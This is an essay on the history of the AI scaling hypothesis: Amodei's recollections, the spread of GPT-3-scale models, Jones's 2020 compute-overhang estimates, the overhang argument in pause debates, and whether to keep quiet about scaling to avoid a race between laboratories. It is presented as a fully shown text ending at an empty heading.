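Dario Amodei, whom Gwern named in 2020 as one of OpenAI's believers in scaling, first noticed its effects at Baidu. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023) that he had joined Andrew Ng's group there from another field, and that the group, which had plenty of data and chips, was simply trying to build the best speech recogniser it could. Amodei added layers, trained for longer and varied the amount of data, and the results improved very regularly. He calls the discovery beginner's luck and thinks a postdoc who had to produce clever new ideas would have been much less likely to make it.

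Published research gives some support to this part of his recollection. Hestness and colleagues cite a 2016 study, with Amodei as first author, in which the error rate of a 68-million-parameter speech model fell as a power law as the amount of training data increased.

The rest depends more heavily on recollection. Just before OpenAI started, Amodei met Ilya Sutskever, who told him, "The models, they just want to learn." Amodei took this to mean that the pattern he had seen in speech was general. Between 2014 and 2017, he says, he looked for it in one area after another and kept finding it, including in the video game Dota and in robotics. Others thought robotics was a counterexample because more scale had not helped, but he thought it only lacked data, and that the curves looked the same within the data available. Alec Radford's work on GPT-1, which could do many different tasks after a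 little additional training on each, finally convinced him about language.

Amodei also wrote the idea down. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he describes an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Its thesis was that clever new methods hardly matter and that about seven things do:

- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
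- the length of training
- an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or reaching a goal
- normalisation and conditioning, which he counts as two and which keep the numbers stable during training

Amodei stresses that the document wasn't about language models in particular. OpenAI was also working on robots and games, and the objective could just as well be winning a game. Its claim was therefore broader than the one people drew from GPT-3, and it is compatible with the reinforcement learning that laboratories later added.

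The document's date is uncertain. Amodei puts it in 2017 but also says that GPT-1 had just come out, and OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on LessWrong, finds the account believable and doubts that he has rewritten his past views to suit the present. Patel's book *The Scaling Era* (2025), an oral history of AI since 2019, adds little independent support where it quotes Amodei, because Patel says in *AMA* that he compiled it mainly from his podcast interviews.

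Amodei remembers being surprisingly unsure about scaling. He says that when he first saw language models scale in 2019, he gave the scaling hypothesis about a 50% chance, which he thought was far more than anyone else would have given it. After GPT-3, he wondered whether to enlarge the models further at all. They seemed to have already captured "the essence of language", and it might have been more efficient to put as much effort into reinforcement learning as into predicting text.

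Gwern's account of 2020 credited OpenAI's success to the courage of its convictions. If Amodei remembers correctly, one of its most committed people gave the scaling hypothesis only about even odds. Betting on those odds is sensible when the prize is enormous and, as Gwern pointed out, a small laboratory has little to lose. DeepMind and Google Brain therefore needn't have rejected the hypothesis to behave differently. A research director who gave it a 15% chance and had a well-funded programme to protect could reasonably have waited for more evidence. This is uncomfortable for anyone deciding whether to publish an essay on the hypothesis, because the essay might raise such a director's estimate from 15% to 30% even if it couldn't prove anything.

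By Amodei's account, not everyone at OpenAI shared the belief either. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and "a group within OpenAI" were among the first to recognise the scaling laws in 2019 and 2020. The group left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. People thus took their conviction about scale with them from Baidu to OpenAI and from OpenAI to a new competitor, and discretion on a public forum could not have prevented this.

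### The models that followed GPT-3

Ganguli and colleagues found that announcements of dense models similar in scale to GPT-3 suddenly became frequent about a year after its release. By early 2022 they could list nine with 100 to 530 billion parameters. Three were Chinese: Huawei's PanGu-α, Inspur's Yuan 1.0 and Baidu's Ernie 3.0 Titan. Naver in South Korea built HyperCLOVA, and AI21 Labs in Israel built Jurassic-1, which had 178 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. The others were Google's LaMDA and FLAN, DeepMind's Gopher, and Megatron-Turing NLG, which was the largest.

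In July 2020 Gwern suggested watching whether anyone beyond a list of usual suspects would take up scaling. In little more than a year, Huawei, Inspur, Baidu, Naver and AI21 Labs had done so, and none of them were on the list. They must have made their decisions before the announcements. In Gopher's case the delay was twelve months. If other laboratories took even half as long to publish, several of them had decided to scale in 2020, while people on LessWrong were still discussing whether anybody would.

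The list of nine is much better evidence about spending than about belief in the scaling hypothesis. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that training a model like GPT-3 costs between one and ten million dollars, which a large company could spend with little belief in the hypothesis. They name several reasons to train one that are unrelated to general intelligence, including building a better search engine, impressing researchers the company hopes to hire, selling other services, and serving national pride.

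Rae and colleagues mention that Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing NLG on the Pile, EleutherAI's open dataset. A project meant to help outsiders thus helped two large companies build the largest dense model of the year. The companies could have collected their own text, as DeepMind did, so the Pile probably only saved them some effort.

Wu Dao, the best-known Chinese model of 2021, is missing from the list because Ganguli and colleagues left out mixture-of-experts models. It had even more parameters than the Switch Transformer. Gwern worried in 2022 that Chinese research was going quiet in an arms race. He found the samples from both Wu Dao and PanGu "generally underwhelming", and later judged much of China's mixture-of-experts research worthless. These parameter counts could easily have misled people who feared a race, because they made Chinese laboratories look more advanced than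 their results did.

If Gwern's outside reading is right, Facebook is the clearest case of a company that spent money on scaling without being convinced of it. In the 2022 update, Gwern noted that Facebook kept buying large amounts of hardware and that its most interesting research depended on scale. Yet its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, scoffed at scaling and proposed elaborate modular designs inspired by the brain. Gwern concluded that the laboratory was adopting scaling grudgingly, because nothing else gave results worth publishing.

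The table sorts the evidence by what each laboratory knew, what its people believed about scale, and what it paid for. Entries marked "recollection" are based on what someone said years later.

| Laboratory | Knew | Believed | Paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Power laws in four fields, December 2017 | That scale reliably improves products, 2017 | About 50 GPU-years of tests, by 2017; Ernie 3.0 Titan, late 2021 |
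| OpenAI | Scaling laws for language, January 2020 | Amodei: general pattern by 2017, even odds in 2019 (recollection) | GPT-2, 2019; GPT-3, 2020 |
| Microsoft | Its own lag behind Google, June 2019 | That scale matters for products, June 2019; nothing visible on general intelligence | Investment in OpenAI, 2019; Turing-NLG, early 2020; Megatron-Turing NLG, 2021 |
| Google Brain | Meena's quality tracks its perplexity, January 2020 | Shazeer: strongly, around 2020 (second-hand report and recollection); leaders' view of general intelligence unclear | T5, 2019; GShard, 2020; Switch Transformer, January 2021; LaMDA and FLAN, 2021 |
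| DeepMind | OpenAI's published results, 2020 | Language models as one ingredient of intelligence, December 2021; earlier views unclear | Gopher: data in 2020, model dated December 2020, published December 2021 |
| Facebook | Others' published results | Largely unconvinced in 2022, in Gwern's judgement from outside | Large computing clusters, by 2022; OPT-175B, May 2022 |
| Huawei, Inspur, Naver, AI21 Labs | GPT-3's published results | No direct evidence | One model each of at least 100 billion parameters, 2021 |

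## The overhang argument

When Gwern was counting the days without a rival to GPT-3, the largest technology companies could already afford a much bigger model than anyone had trained. An overhang is a gap between what people could build with existing money and hardware and what they have built. Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, argued in July 2020 that this gap was enormous and that GPT-3 would make companies close it suddenly. If he was right, persuading more people of the scaling hypothesis looked risky, but others took the same gap as a reason to scale early.

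### Money, hardware and copies

People use "overhang" for several different gaps. In *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Stein-Perlman (2023) reports that friends gave different answers when asked what the term meant, and advises writers to define it or avoid it.

Jones mainly had unspent money in mind. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) similarly defines an overhang as the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to, especially by using more training compute.

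An older meaning of "overhang" concerns unused hardware. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* describes how new algorithms could use existing computers far more efficiently, so that AGI might need only a small fraction of the machines already available. Such an overhang can arise without anyone spending more. One commenter on Jones's post gave the small example of XLNet, a language model then more than a year old, which had just done about as well on a few-shot task as a GPT-3-type model over ten times its size.

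Training a model also costs much more than running it, a gap Gwern called the "neural net overhang". GPT-3 cost millions of dollars to train and pennies to run, and another commenter calculated that it could write about 700 pages an hour on the power a car's air conditioner uses. Whoever finishes training a model therefore already has enough hardware to run many copies. devrandom (2024) estimated the number for Meta's Llama 3 in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version on about 24,000 chips, each able to produce about 2,000 tokens a second. If one copy needs 40 tokens a second, the cluster can run 1.2 million copies.

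It's less clear what a million copies could do. People who replied to devrandom pointed out that identical copies share the same blind spots, and that large organisations get more done than one person without being much smarter. In the thread under Jones's post, someone found the gap reassuring, because a model that expensive to train can't quickly retrain itself. The reply was that it wouldn't have to, because it could learn new tasks from examples in a prompt, and its owner could use it to train much smaller models that did nearly the same work.

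### Jones's estimate

*Are we in an AI overhang?* starts from an estimate that GPT-3's training compute cost about $5 million, to which Jones added a guess of $10 million for labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and the same on capital investment, which he rounded to $100 billion for the three together. He thought it entirely plausible that a company would spend $1 billion or more on a model 100 times larger. Waymo was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from market. Jones argued that executives only had to stop thinking of language processing as "cutesy blue-sky research" and start asking how soon it would make a profit.

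Jones then gave two prices for a petaflop/s-day of compute. The higher one assumes Nvidia's V100 chips at $10,000 each, performing 30 trillion operations a second. A petaflop/s takes 33 of them, and spreading their price over a year gives a little over $900 a day, which he rounded to $1,000. The lower price assumes a $1,000 gaming card that reaches 125 trillion operations a second with its tensor cores, circuits designed for neural network arithmetic. That works out at about $22, and Jones used $25.

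| Training run | Petaflop/s-days | Cost at $1,000 each | Cost at $25 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3,640 | $3.6 million | $91,000 |
| 100 times GPT-3 | 364,000 | $364 million | $9.1 million |
| 1,000 times GPT-3 | 3.64 million | $3.6 billion | $91 million |

A laboratory would probably pay more than the lower price, which implies that GPT-3 needed less than $100,000 of computing. Jones suspected that if anyone could reach that efficiency, GPT-3 would have appeared much sooner. Both prices leave out electricity, networking and staff, and assume that the chips run at their rated speed all year. But his argument also works at the higher price, since $364 million is less than 0.4% of the three companies' combined annual spending.

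One commenter objected that the cost of a single run is misleading because researchers usually train a model many times with different settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had apparently trained the full-sized GPT-3 only once. OpenAI had found a problem with contaminated data but decided that a second run would cost too much. The scaling laws made a single attempt less risky. OpenAI's decision also shows that the cost was not small for every organization, even if it was for Google.

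Jones thought the technology industry could plausibly pay for a model up to 1,000 times larger very soon. If that model clearly outperformed people in much of the economy, he expected investment to keep growing, perhaps towards $1 trillion, his figure for the Apollo programme's share of GDP in today's terms. If it didn't, he thought the world would merely have a better Google and progress would slow.

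### What could have stopped it

Jones also considered what might hold a company back even if it had the money.

**Data.** He assumed that the amount of text should grow with the square root of compute, so a run with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would need about 10 trillion tokens. The world's 130 million books contain more words than that, and he would have been surprised if data had been the limit. DeepMind's Chinchilla results later implied that he had underestimated the need, since at twenty tokens per parameter, a run with only 100 times GPT-3's compute would need about 10 trillion tokens. The number of books in the world also doesn't show how much text a company can obtain, and one commenter thought data was the real limit on larger models.

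Jones estimated that training GPT-3 would occupy about 500 V100s for a year. A thousandfold increase would mean networking 500,000 of them. He admitted that he didn't know enough about distributed training to judge whether this was a serious problem. He guessed that better algorithms could get around it, though testing them might take longer than a few months. DeepMind's engineering trouble with Gopher, which took only 1.6 times GPT-3's compute, suggests that he should have taken the networking problem more seriously.

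Those 500 chips cost $5 million, which Jones put at about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres. On the same figures, a run 100 times larger would take an entire quarter's sales, and there would not be enough chips for several companies to attempt one at the same time. Nvidia could increase production, but Jones thought it would struggle to do so within months.

A run 100 times larger than GPT-3's would use 36 times the 10,000 petaflop/s-days at which Kaplan and colleagues expected their scaling laws to break down. Jones suspected that this limit came from the short passages in their experiments, only 1,024 tokens long, but wondered whether he was misunderstanding something. Gwern thought GPT-3's longer passages, at 2,048 tokens, had probably raised the limit. His upper figure of a million petaflop/s-days would allow a run 100 times larger than GPT-3's, but not one 1,000 times larger.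 The specific estimate of the breakdown point became much less relevant in 2022, when DeepMind's new scaling laws replaced the ones it was based on.

Jones worried less about profits and running costs. Rivals could imitate a trained model more easily than a patented drug, which might drive profits towards zero, but he expected replacing human work to bring in enough money to support many companies. He estimated that GPT-3 produced 500 pages per dollar and that a model 1,000 times larger would cost $2 a page, still cheap compared with a human writer. His own assumption about data implies a much lower price. If a thousandfold increase in compute is split between 32 times more text and a model 32 times larger, a page costs about six cents.

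None of these constraints made a hundredfold increase impossible. But Jones thought the problems of networking, chip supply and longer passages could each take more than a few months to solve, so his own list was a good reason to doubt his date.

### How the forecast fared

Nine months later, a commenter pointed out that nobody had announced a project using anything close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones agreed that reality had "substantially undershot" his fears. He now found his post "pretty 'shrill'" and regretted not making more concrete predictions. He still saw a substantial chance of something ten times larger within 18 months, but considered a hundredfold increase very unlikely in that time. Eighteen months was the longest period he thought "measured in months" could cover.

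He thought his mistake was assuming that his own reaction to GPT-3 was typical. It had led him to change careers, and he knew nobody else who had done the same. He still believed that projects could have vastly larger budgets, so in that sense the overhang remained. But persuading the people who held those budgets had been much harder than he expected, which he said he was "not unhappy" about.

Even the tenfold model was late. In January 2022, eighteen months after Jones's post, the largest dense model announced was Megatron-Turing NLG, which had three times GPT-3's parameters and would have needed three times the compute to train on the same amount of text. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the growth in training compute at frontier laboratories at about five times a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase over GPT-3 would take almost three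 years from the publication of its paper, until spring 2023. Jones was right that companies would eventually pay for much larger models, but he expected them to move several times faster than they did.

Epoch AI offers two reasons why companies don't immediately spend all the money they could. First, they don't know what the returns will be, so they would rather increase compute tenfold, sell products based on the result, and then decide whether to continue. Second, large amounts of compute take time to obtain. A company can rent up to about $30 million of compute almost at once. Buying between $30 million and $1 billion of chips takes around half a year, and a $3 billion investment requires a new data centre, which takes one to two years.

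At Jones's higher price, the hundredfold run falls in the half-year range. The comparison is loose, because the estimates refer to a laboratory's whole stock of compute and to a later market. Still, delivery times alone probably don't explain a delay of almost three years. Uncertainty about the returns and the difficulty Jones described in persuading people explain more of it.

### Two policies from the same gap

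Companies have the money and hardware for a vastly larger model, but their leaders don't yet believe it would work. Because of this overhang, people who favour discretion fear that a persuasive essay might convince those leaders to jump straight to that model, leaving safety researchers with no intermediate systems to learn from.

For this to happen, publicity has to change the right people's minds, and those people have to be able to act quickly. Jones's post is a small test of this. Slashdot reprinted the opening of *Are we in an AI overhang?*, and LessWrong's curators promoted the post after considering the risk, but no hundredfold project followed within months. DeepMind did decide to scale in 2020, but it took a step of 1.6 times, which is consistent with a race but doesn't look like the sudden jump Jones feared. The test is weak evidence about whether his post influenced anyone, because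 GPT-3 was already attracting attention.

In the August 2020 discussion of OpenAI, Veedrac drew the opposite conclusion from the overhang. He compared the danger in existing methods to uranium already lying around, which laboratories were refining in microgram quantities. He thought the worst outcome would be for researchers to solve all the hard problems of AI before trying larger versions of what they already had. The last step to superhuman AI would then be trivial, requiring only money. If laboratories scaled up early, further progress would depend on research and thought, and people could more easily see what was coming. Veedrac accepted that AGI might arrive slightly sooner as a result.

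He was defending OpenAI's large models, and didn't discuss essays about them. But if early scaling is safer, encouraging other companies to scale early may be safer too. This conclusion depends on several further assumptions:

- Somebody will eventually use the overhang, whatever anyone says now.
- The gap will grow in the meantime, as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve.
- The largest models that companies can afford today are not yet dangerous.
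- Spending the money now doesn't create a new overhang.

Adam Shimi questioned the third assumption, asking what would happen if OpenAI reached AGI while it was speeding up. Early scaling makes later progress smoother only if returns diminish before AGI, and Shimi saw no sign that they were diminishing.

This was a serious problem for anyone deciding what to say in 2020, since nobody knew what a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 could do. If such a model would be harmless, a sudden jump to that size would be harmless too and keeping quiet would prevent little harm, but if it would be dangerous, scaling early meant building it early. Models well beyond that size are now in use and have not caused a catastrophe, which supports Veedrac's view of the hundredfold step. But Shimi was right not to count on diminishing returns, because capabilities have improved faster since 2024 than before.

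The assumption that the overhang is fixed has held up worst. Veedrac compared existing computing capacity to uranium already lying around, but the success of AI products has since funded much more capacity. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, as factories switched from making other chips to making AI chips. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, but much of it happened because companies had shown that large models were worth paying for.

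Scaling early can use up one overhang but enlarge another, because it also increases the number of copies of a model that a laboratory can run. A model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the text, takes 100 times as much compute to train but only about ten times as much to run. Training it in the same length of time as the smaller model therefore requires a cluster 100 times as large, which can then run about ten times as many copies of the larger model as the smaller cluster could run of the smaller one.

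Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nevertheless used a version of Veedrac's argument in February 2023. He wrote that reaching AGI sooner would probably mean a slower takeoff (AI's progress from roughly human ability to far beyond it), because there would be less of a compute overhang. Epoch AI notes that in early 2024 he tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure. If he had succeeded, he would have greatly increased the supply of hardware, which was the danger in his earlier argument.

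### The argument returns in the debate over a pause

From 2023, people used the overhang argument in debates about whether governments should limit the size of training runs. They argued that money, chips and better algorithms would accumulate under a limit, and that progress would speed up suddenly when the limit ended. Silence about scaling resembles such a limit, except that nobody enforces it and anyone can end it by speaking.

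According to AI Impacts, a limit can cause such a leap only if it ends suddenly or laboratories find a way around it, and if they can then catch up with where they would have been. They might quickly return to an underlying curve of progress, or they might resume at the old rate, so that a two-year pause leaves them two years behind. AI Impacts expected something in between. As a thought experiment, it asked how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of its size in 2018. A very large run goes better for a laboratory that has recently done a fairly large one, and each successful model brings in revenue and talent, so a laboratory that has stopped misses these benefits.

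Silence could easily meet the first condition, because one convincing result can end it. Catching up is harder, as DeepMind found when it built Gopher.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2024) attacks the argument more directly than *Cruxes for overhang* (September 2023). It concedes that a pause could create an overhang but calls this a second-order effect, which people shouldn't assume is larger than the delay itself. It argues that a pause would reduce demand for chips, research and engineers, so all of these would grow more slowly. Laboratories would still need time to use up whatever had accumulated, and safety researchers would lose out only if that took much less time than the gradual progress it replaced.

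A commenter estimated how large the leap could be after a three-year pause. Three new generations of chips might give 64 times as much compute for the same money. Better algorithms might contribute another factor of 64, and companies' willingness to spend might double each year, for a factor of eight. Multiplied together, these would make the first run after the pause about 32,000 times larger. The post's author replied that this ignored the effect of a pause on demand, since Nvidia would probably change its production plans if its largest customers stopped. The commenter answered that people would still buy chips for video games and for running existing models. Another participant thought the disagreement was about the type of pause. Stopping nearly all AI research would leave only hardware improving, but a limit on the largest runs would let most other progress continue.

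Keeping quiet in 2020 would have been closer to the second type. Chips and algorithms would have kept improving for other reasons while the largest models stayed small, so silence could have left a bigger gap for whoever noticed it later. But the 32,000-fold figure assumes that a company would spend the whole gain on one run. In the two and a half years after GPT-3, when money was available and the evidence was public, companies scaled up their training runs in much smaller steps.

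By 2026, scaling was limited by a lack of hardware rather than a lack of conviction. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, reports that frontier laboratories were worried they had spent too little on compute, or had failed to secure the chips, energy and data centres they needed. A few months earlier, people had been talking about a bubble. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes rents for four-year-old chips rising because customers wanted every chip available. Laboratories that want to scale faster but can't buy the means to do it have very little overhang of the kind Jones described.

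## The case for keeping quiet

After Gwern commented on why Google and DeepMind had no rival to GPT-3, a LessWrong user called DragonGod thanked Gwern and planned to share the comment on Reddit and on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers. Another commenter wasn't sure it was good for the comment to get a lot of attention. This person wrote that OpenAI was more altruistic than a typical AI research group, and that the comment was "essentially a persuasive essay for why other groups should compete with them". DragonGod answered that it had already spread a little, because the physicist Michael Nielsen had shared it on Twitter and 29 people had passed it on.

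Spelled out, the objection is an argument with five premises:

1. Scaling works, so larger networks of the existing kind will become powerful enough to be dangerous.
2. Rivals who could afford to build them do not yet believe this.
3. Arguing for it in public would help to convince those rivals.
4. More competitors make a bad outcome more likely.
5. No benefit of speaking outweighs that harm.

Anyone who accepts all five premises should not make the case for scaling publicly. The remark about altruism strengthens the fourth premise, because new competitors do more damage if they overtake an unusually careful leader.

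The first two premises are in tension. The stronger the evidence that scaling works, the harder it is to believe that well-informed rivals have missed it, and if the evidence is weak, a careful reader at Google will find Gwern's case weak too. Gwern explained the rivals' failure by saying they were too set in their ways to admit a mistake until it was too late. But a forum comment would have little effect on a laboratory that nothing will persuade. Anyone who worried about the comment spreading therefore had to accept Gwern's account of what the laboratories thought while doubting that they were as stubborn as he said.

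### Could a comment change a company's mind?

Andy Jones attacked the second and third premises together. He thought executives hardly needed Gwern to make them ask why a competitor had something they lacked, because OpenAI's public interface to GPT-3 had made the evidence obvious to everyone. He was puzzled that OpenAI had opened the interface, since this gave its rivals months of warning about what it meant to sell. Perhaps OpenAI hadn't expected developers to take to it so eagerly, or had thought it a cool thing to do. Or perhaps it was showing investors how the models would make money, in the hope of raising the $10 billion it would need to keep up with Google. If that last guess is right, OpenAI wanted the attention, and outsiders who kept quiet on its behalf were withholding information it wanted to publicize.

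The interface also provided a different kind of evidence, because a Google engineer with access could test the model directly, whereas Gwern's comment offered an outsider's opinion of the engineer's bosses. But Jones's reply doesn't fully answer the worry. The interface showed what one model could do, and someone still had to argue that a model a hundred times larger would do much more, as Gwern's comment and essay did.

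The reply to Jones was the comparison with carmakers, which had been slow to switch to electric cars even though the idea was easy to think of. Gwern agreed and added that the carmakers had had no "fire alarm", an event that would have forced them to stop treating the change as distant.

CleanTechnica's *What Holds Up Automakers From Catching Up To Tesla* (2018) gives a plausible account of why carmakers were slow to catch up. Toyota had repeatedly announced big plans for electric cars but produced few, because its revenue came from petrol and hybrid cars and it had researched fuel cells for years. Carmakers were also reporting record profits, so they saw little reason to change. Toyota is probably the carmaker closest to DeepMind as Gwern described it, because it favoured a technology of its own rather than merely delaying one it accepted.

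The comparison supports the second premise but weakens the third. If a company can fail to act on an obvious truth for fifteen years, one more person pointing it out is unlikely to make it act. By October 2021, about fifteen months after the exchange on LessWrong, General Motors had committed to going all-electric, and Engine No. 1 (2021), an investment firm, credited the wider shift to public policy, innovation and consumer demand, without mentioning persuasive essays.

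The carmakers' caution may also have been reasonable. Axios' *Next roadblock for electric cars* (2023) reported that Volkswagen and Mercedes had delayed or adjusted their electric plans, and that Mazda was dropping a slow-selling model, while buyers waited for lower prices and better technology. A company can believe in a change and still be right to wait, so an outsider who sees only the waiting can't tell whether the company needs convincing.

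A supporter of silence could answer that an essay only has to help one employee who already believes in scaling win over a director. This is the most plausible way for a forum post to influence a company's budget, but at DeepMind such an employee already had a document to use. Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, that Geoffrey Irving brought a memo arguing for scaling up language models when he moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. He circulated it months before Gwern wrote anything about GPT-3. In Hao's account, however, it was GPT-3 that convinced DeepMind to put more resources into language models.

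The second premise is most defensible as a claim about how much companies would commit to scaling. In a later comment, Gwern conceded that there had been some imitation of GPT-3 but pointed out that nobody had built a model a hundred times larger. Gwern thought a tenth of the cost of one failed drug would pay for much more progress than GPT-3 had brought, and still attributed the inaction to nobody at the relevant companies truly believing in scaling. On this view, silence could no longer stop rivals from matching GPT-3, but it could still help preserve their reluctance to go far beyond it.

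### What one more competitor does

*Racing to the Precipice* has a model that quantifies the fourth premise. Under the same assumptions as the earlier two-team calculation, the chance of disaster with *n* teams is 1 − 1/*n* if nobody knows any team's capability and 1 − 1/(*n* + 1) if each team knows its own.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
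| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

In this model, letting every team learn its own strength raises the risk exactly as much as adding another team. A persuasive public case for scaling might both draw in a company that had stayed out and give the others a better idea of where they stand. The first few competitors add most of the risk. A third team raises it by 17 percentage points and a tenth by only about one, so keeping quiet helps most while few teams are racing.

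Under the model, even a single comment might be worrying. Suppose three teams are racing in ignorance, and a comment has a one per cent chance of bringing in a fourth. The risk goes up by about 0.08 percentage points, or one in 1,200, which is small but still an enormous expected harm if the disaster kills everyone. The comment would be worth publishing only if it lowered the risk by at least as much in some other way, such as by moving safety researchers onto the systems that laboratories will actually build. The one per cent is invented, though, and nobody in the thread offered a figure of their own. The fifth premise depends on how much a comment raises the risk and how much it lowers it, and no one had tried to estimate either.

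More competitors could be dangerous even if they didn't speed up development, because the more people who have an AGI, the more likely it is that somebody will use one before it is safe. In a separate LessWrong discussion, a commenter contrasted AGI with nuclear weapons, which threaten people whenever anyone uses them. An AGI could make a great deal of money and save many lives without threatening anybody, so its owners would find it hard to leave it switched off.

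The concern about competitors also applied to OpenAI itself. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, the blogger Hoffman argues that having a credible close competitor made DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been on its own. By sharing its results, OpenAI also made it easier for others to catch up with DeepMind, including some who might care less about safety than either laboratory. Hoffman points out that DeepMind had put resources into safety research too. Anyone who wanted to protect OpenAI's lead therefore needed a reason to think OpenAI was more careful than DeepMind, not just "more altruistic than a typical research group".

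### Was the leader the careful one?

In July 2020, outsiders had some grounds for trusting OpenAI because of its Charter and its slow release of GPT-2. They couldn't see the dispute among its leaders about what to do with GPT-3.

In Hao's account, Dario Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. He thought a bigger model would give OpenAI a longer lead, and so more time to make the technology safe. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer from Microsoft, at a time when researchers called a model large if it had trained on a few dozen. Some colleagues preferred to enlarge the model gradually, which they thought was more scientific and predictable. Amodei got his way, with support from Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever.

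Amodei, at least, had not wanted OpenAI to release the interface so soon, but the company opened it within weeks of publishing the GPT-3 paper. Jones called that interface compelling evidence. According to Hao, some of Amodei's group came to believe that Altman had decided on the release in advance and let those who disagreed think they had a say until it was too late.

Amodei's plan was itself a kind of silence, since it called for developing AI quickly behind closed doors and releasing it slowly. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Hao's book, summarizes his view as speeding up AI development while holding back its adoption. The plan had a serious flaw from the start, because Amodei had coauthored both the scaling laws paper and the GPT-3 paper. These papers showed rivals how loss falls with scale and how OpenAI had built the model, so people who feared a race had supplied much of the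 best evidence for entering it. *Gods and Demons* also counts scaling laws among the projects that began as safety work and ended up driving OpenAI's commercial success.

On 29 December, OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei was leaving. The statement was friendly on all sides. OpenAI said he had always shared its goal of responsible AI, and that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. On LessWrong, one commenter thought worse of OpenAI's effect on AI risk after the news, especially since Chris Olah, who studied what happens inside neural networks, and Jack Clark, who ran policy, were also leaving. The commenter was waiting to see what Paul Christiano and his alignment team would do, and a reply reported that Christiano had left too. Several people who had worked on GPT-3 and the scaling laws also left, and most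 of those named in the thread soon joined Anthropic, the company Amodei founded in 2021.

The people best placed to be the careful leader were also the ones most eager to scale. In a 2023 interview with Fortune, Amodei said that his group believed two things more strongly than most people at OpenAI: that models would get better with more compute almost without end, and that scaling them up would also need something more, which he called alignment or safety. The group's departure can be read as a split between the careful and the careless, and the belief about safety supports that reading. But in a later interview, reported by NDTV, he again gave his belief in scaling as a main reason for leaving, and said he didn't feel OpenAI had fully accepted his group's vision.

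Their motives were mixed in other ways. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* summarises an investigation by Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer. Hagey found plenty of evidence for the official story about safety. One early quarrel was about whether OpenAI might someday sell AGI to governments, or to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei found the idea unacceptable, but OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman did not. Hagey also describes personal slights and a struggle for control of the language models, in which Amodei tried to minimise Brockman's influence. Hao likewise thinks that the disagreement over safety was real but was also about power, and that Anthropic came to differ from OpenAI more in style than in substance.

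The departures weaken the argument for protecting OpenAI in particular. If the staff who took the dangers most seriously could lose an argument about releasing GPT-3 and be gone within months, no one could safely count on the company to stay altruistic. A supporter of silence could hope that Anthropic would get ahead instead, but Anthropic was another competitor, and belief in scaling hastened its founding. One of those who left told Hao that the group was "on a clock" because the scaling laws meant frontier models would keep getting more expensive to build, so they had to leave soon or be unable to compete.

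This means the fourth premise is safest when it is only about numbers and makes no claim about who was ahead. It doesn't show that a rival would have handled a lead better.

### The decision to promote Jones's post

LessWrong's moderators faced the same question about *Are we in an AI overhang?* itself, because they "curate" certain posts, which sends them to many more readers. Oliver Habryka, announcing that they were curating this one, said he liked its many small estimates. He also praised Gwern's comment, which someone had hoped would get less attention, for helping him map the field. Habryka admitted he had worried that promoting the idea of an overhang might encourage companies to scale up drastically without concern for safety. After talking to others, he decided that the post added little risk, and he gave several reasons when Jones asked what had convinced him.

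Habryka expected open discussion of an overhang to help people coordinate if one existed. He had the impression that Jones's outlook was already reasonably common in machine learning, so having slightly fewer believers would make little difference. But a good summary might create common knowledge, where everyone knows something and knows that the others know it.

That position is coherent, because many researchers can hold a belief privately while each assumes the rest would laugh at it. But common knowledge helps anyone who wants to act on it. Safety researchers might use it to agree on a plan, and a research director who had kept quiet about scaling for fear of ridicule might use it to ask for a larger budget. Companies that know their rivals believe in scaling also have another reason to hurry. Habryka didn't say who would coordinate with whom, or about what. He also relied on a view of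 the field that Gwern had flatly denied, at least for the two most important laboratories, in the comment Habryka had just praised.

Common knowledge was slow to form in any case. About a year and a half later, a commenter on the same post reported that many engineers who trained large models expected AGI within five to ten years, and complained that LessWrong users still discussed this far too little, given how many people seemed to believe it.

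Habryka also thought the post stressed safety more than others of its kind, and that a post written in its place probably wouldn't. That may be true compared with an investor's newsletter, but Jones spends most of the post on the cost of chips, the budgets of three technology companies and the obstacles to a larger training run. He gives his worry a few sentences and doesn't suggest any precautions, so an executive could read the whole post as a business case. Habryka's claim about a replacement also assumes that someone was about to write one.

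His last reason was that declining to promote the post would mostly deprive the readers who could use it best, since curation mainly reached people who cared about safety and the post had already attracted many readers on Hacker News. This is the strongest of his reasons, although LessWrong's safety-minded readers included staff at the laboratories. Awkwardly, the argument gets easier to use each time somebody acts on it. DragonGod planned to share Gwern's comment, and when another reader worried about that, DragonGod could say that it had already spread. Anyone who passes on a dangerous idea can point to those who passed it on before, even if none of them judged that spreading it was good.

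### "The secret is out"

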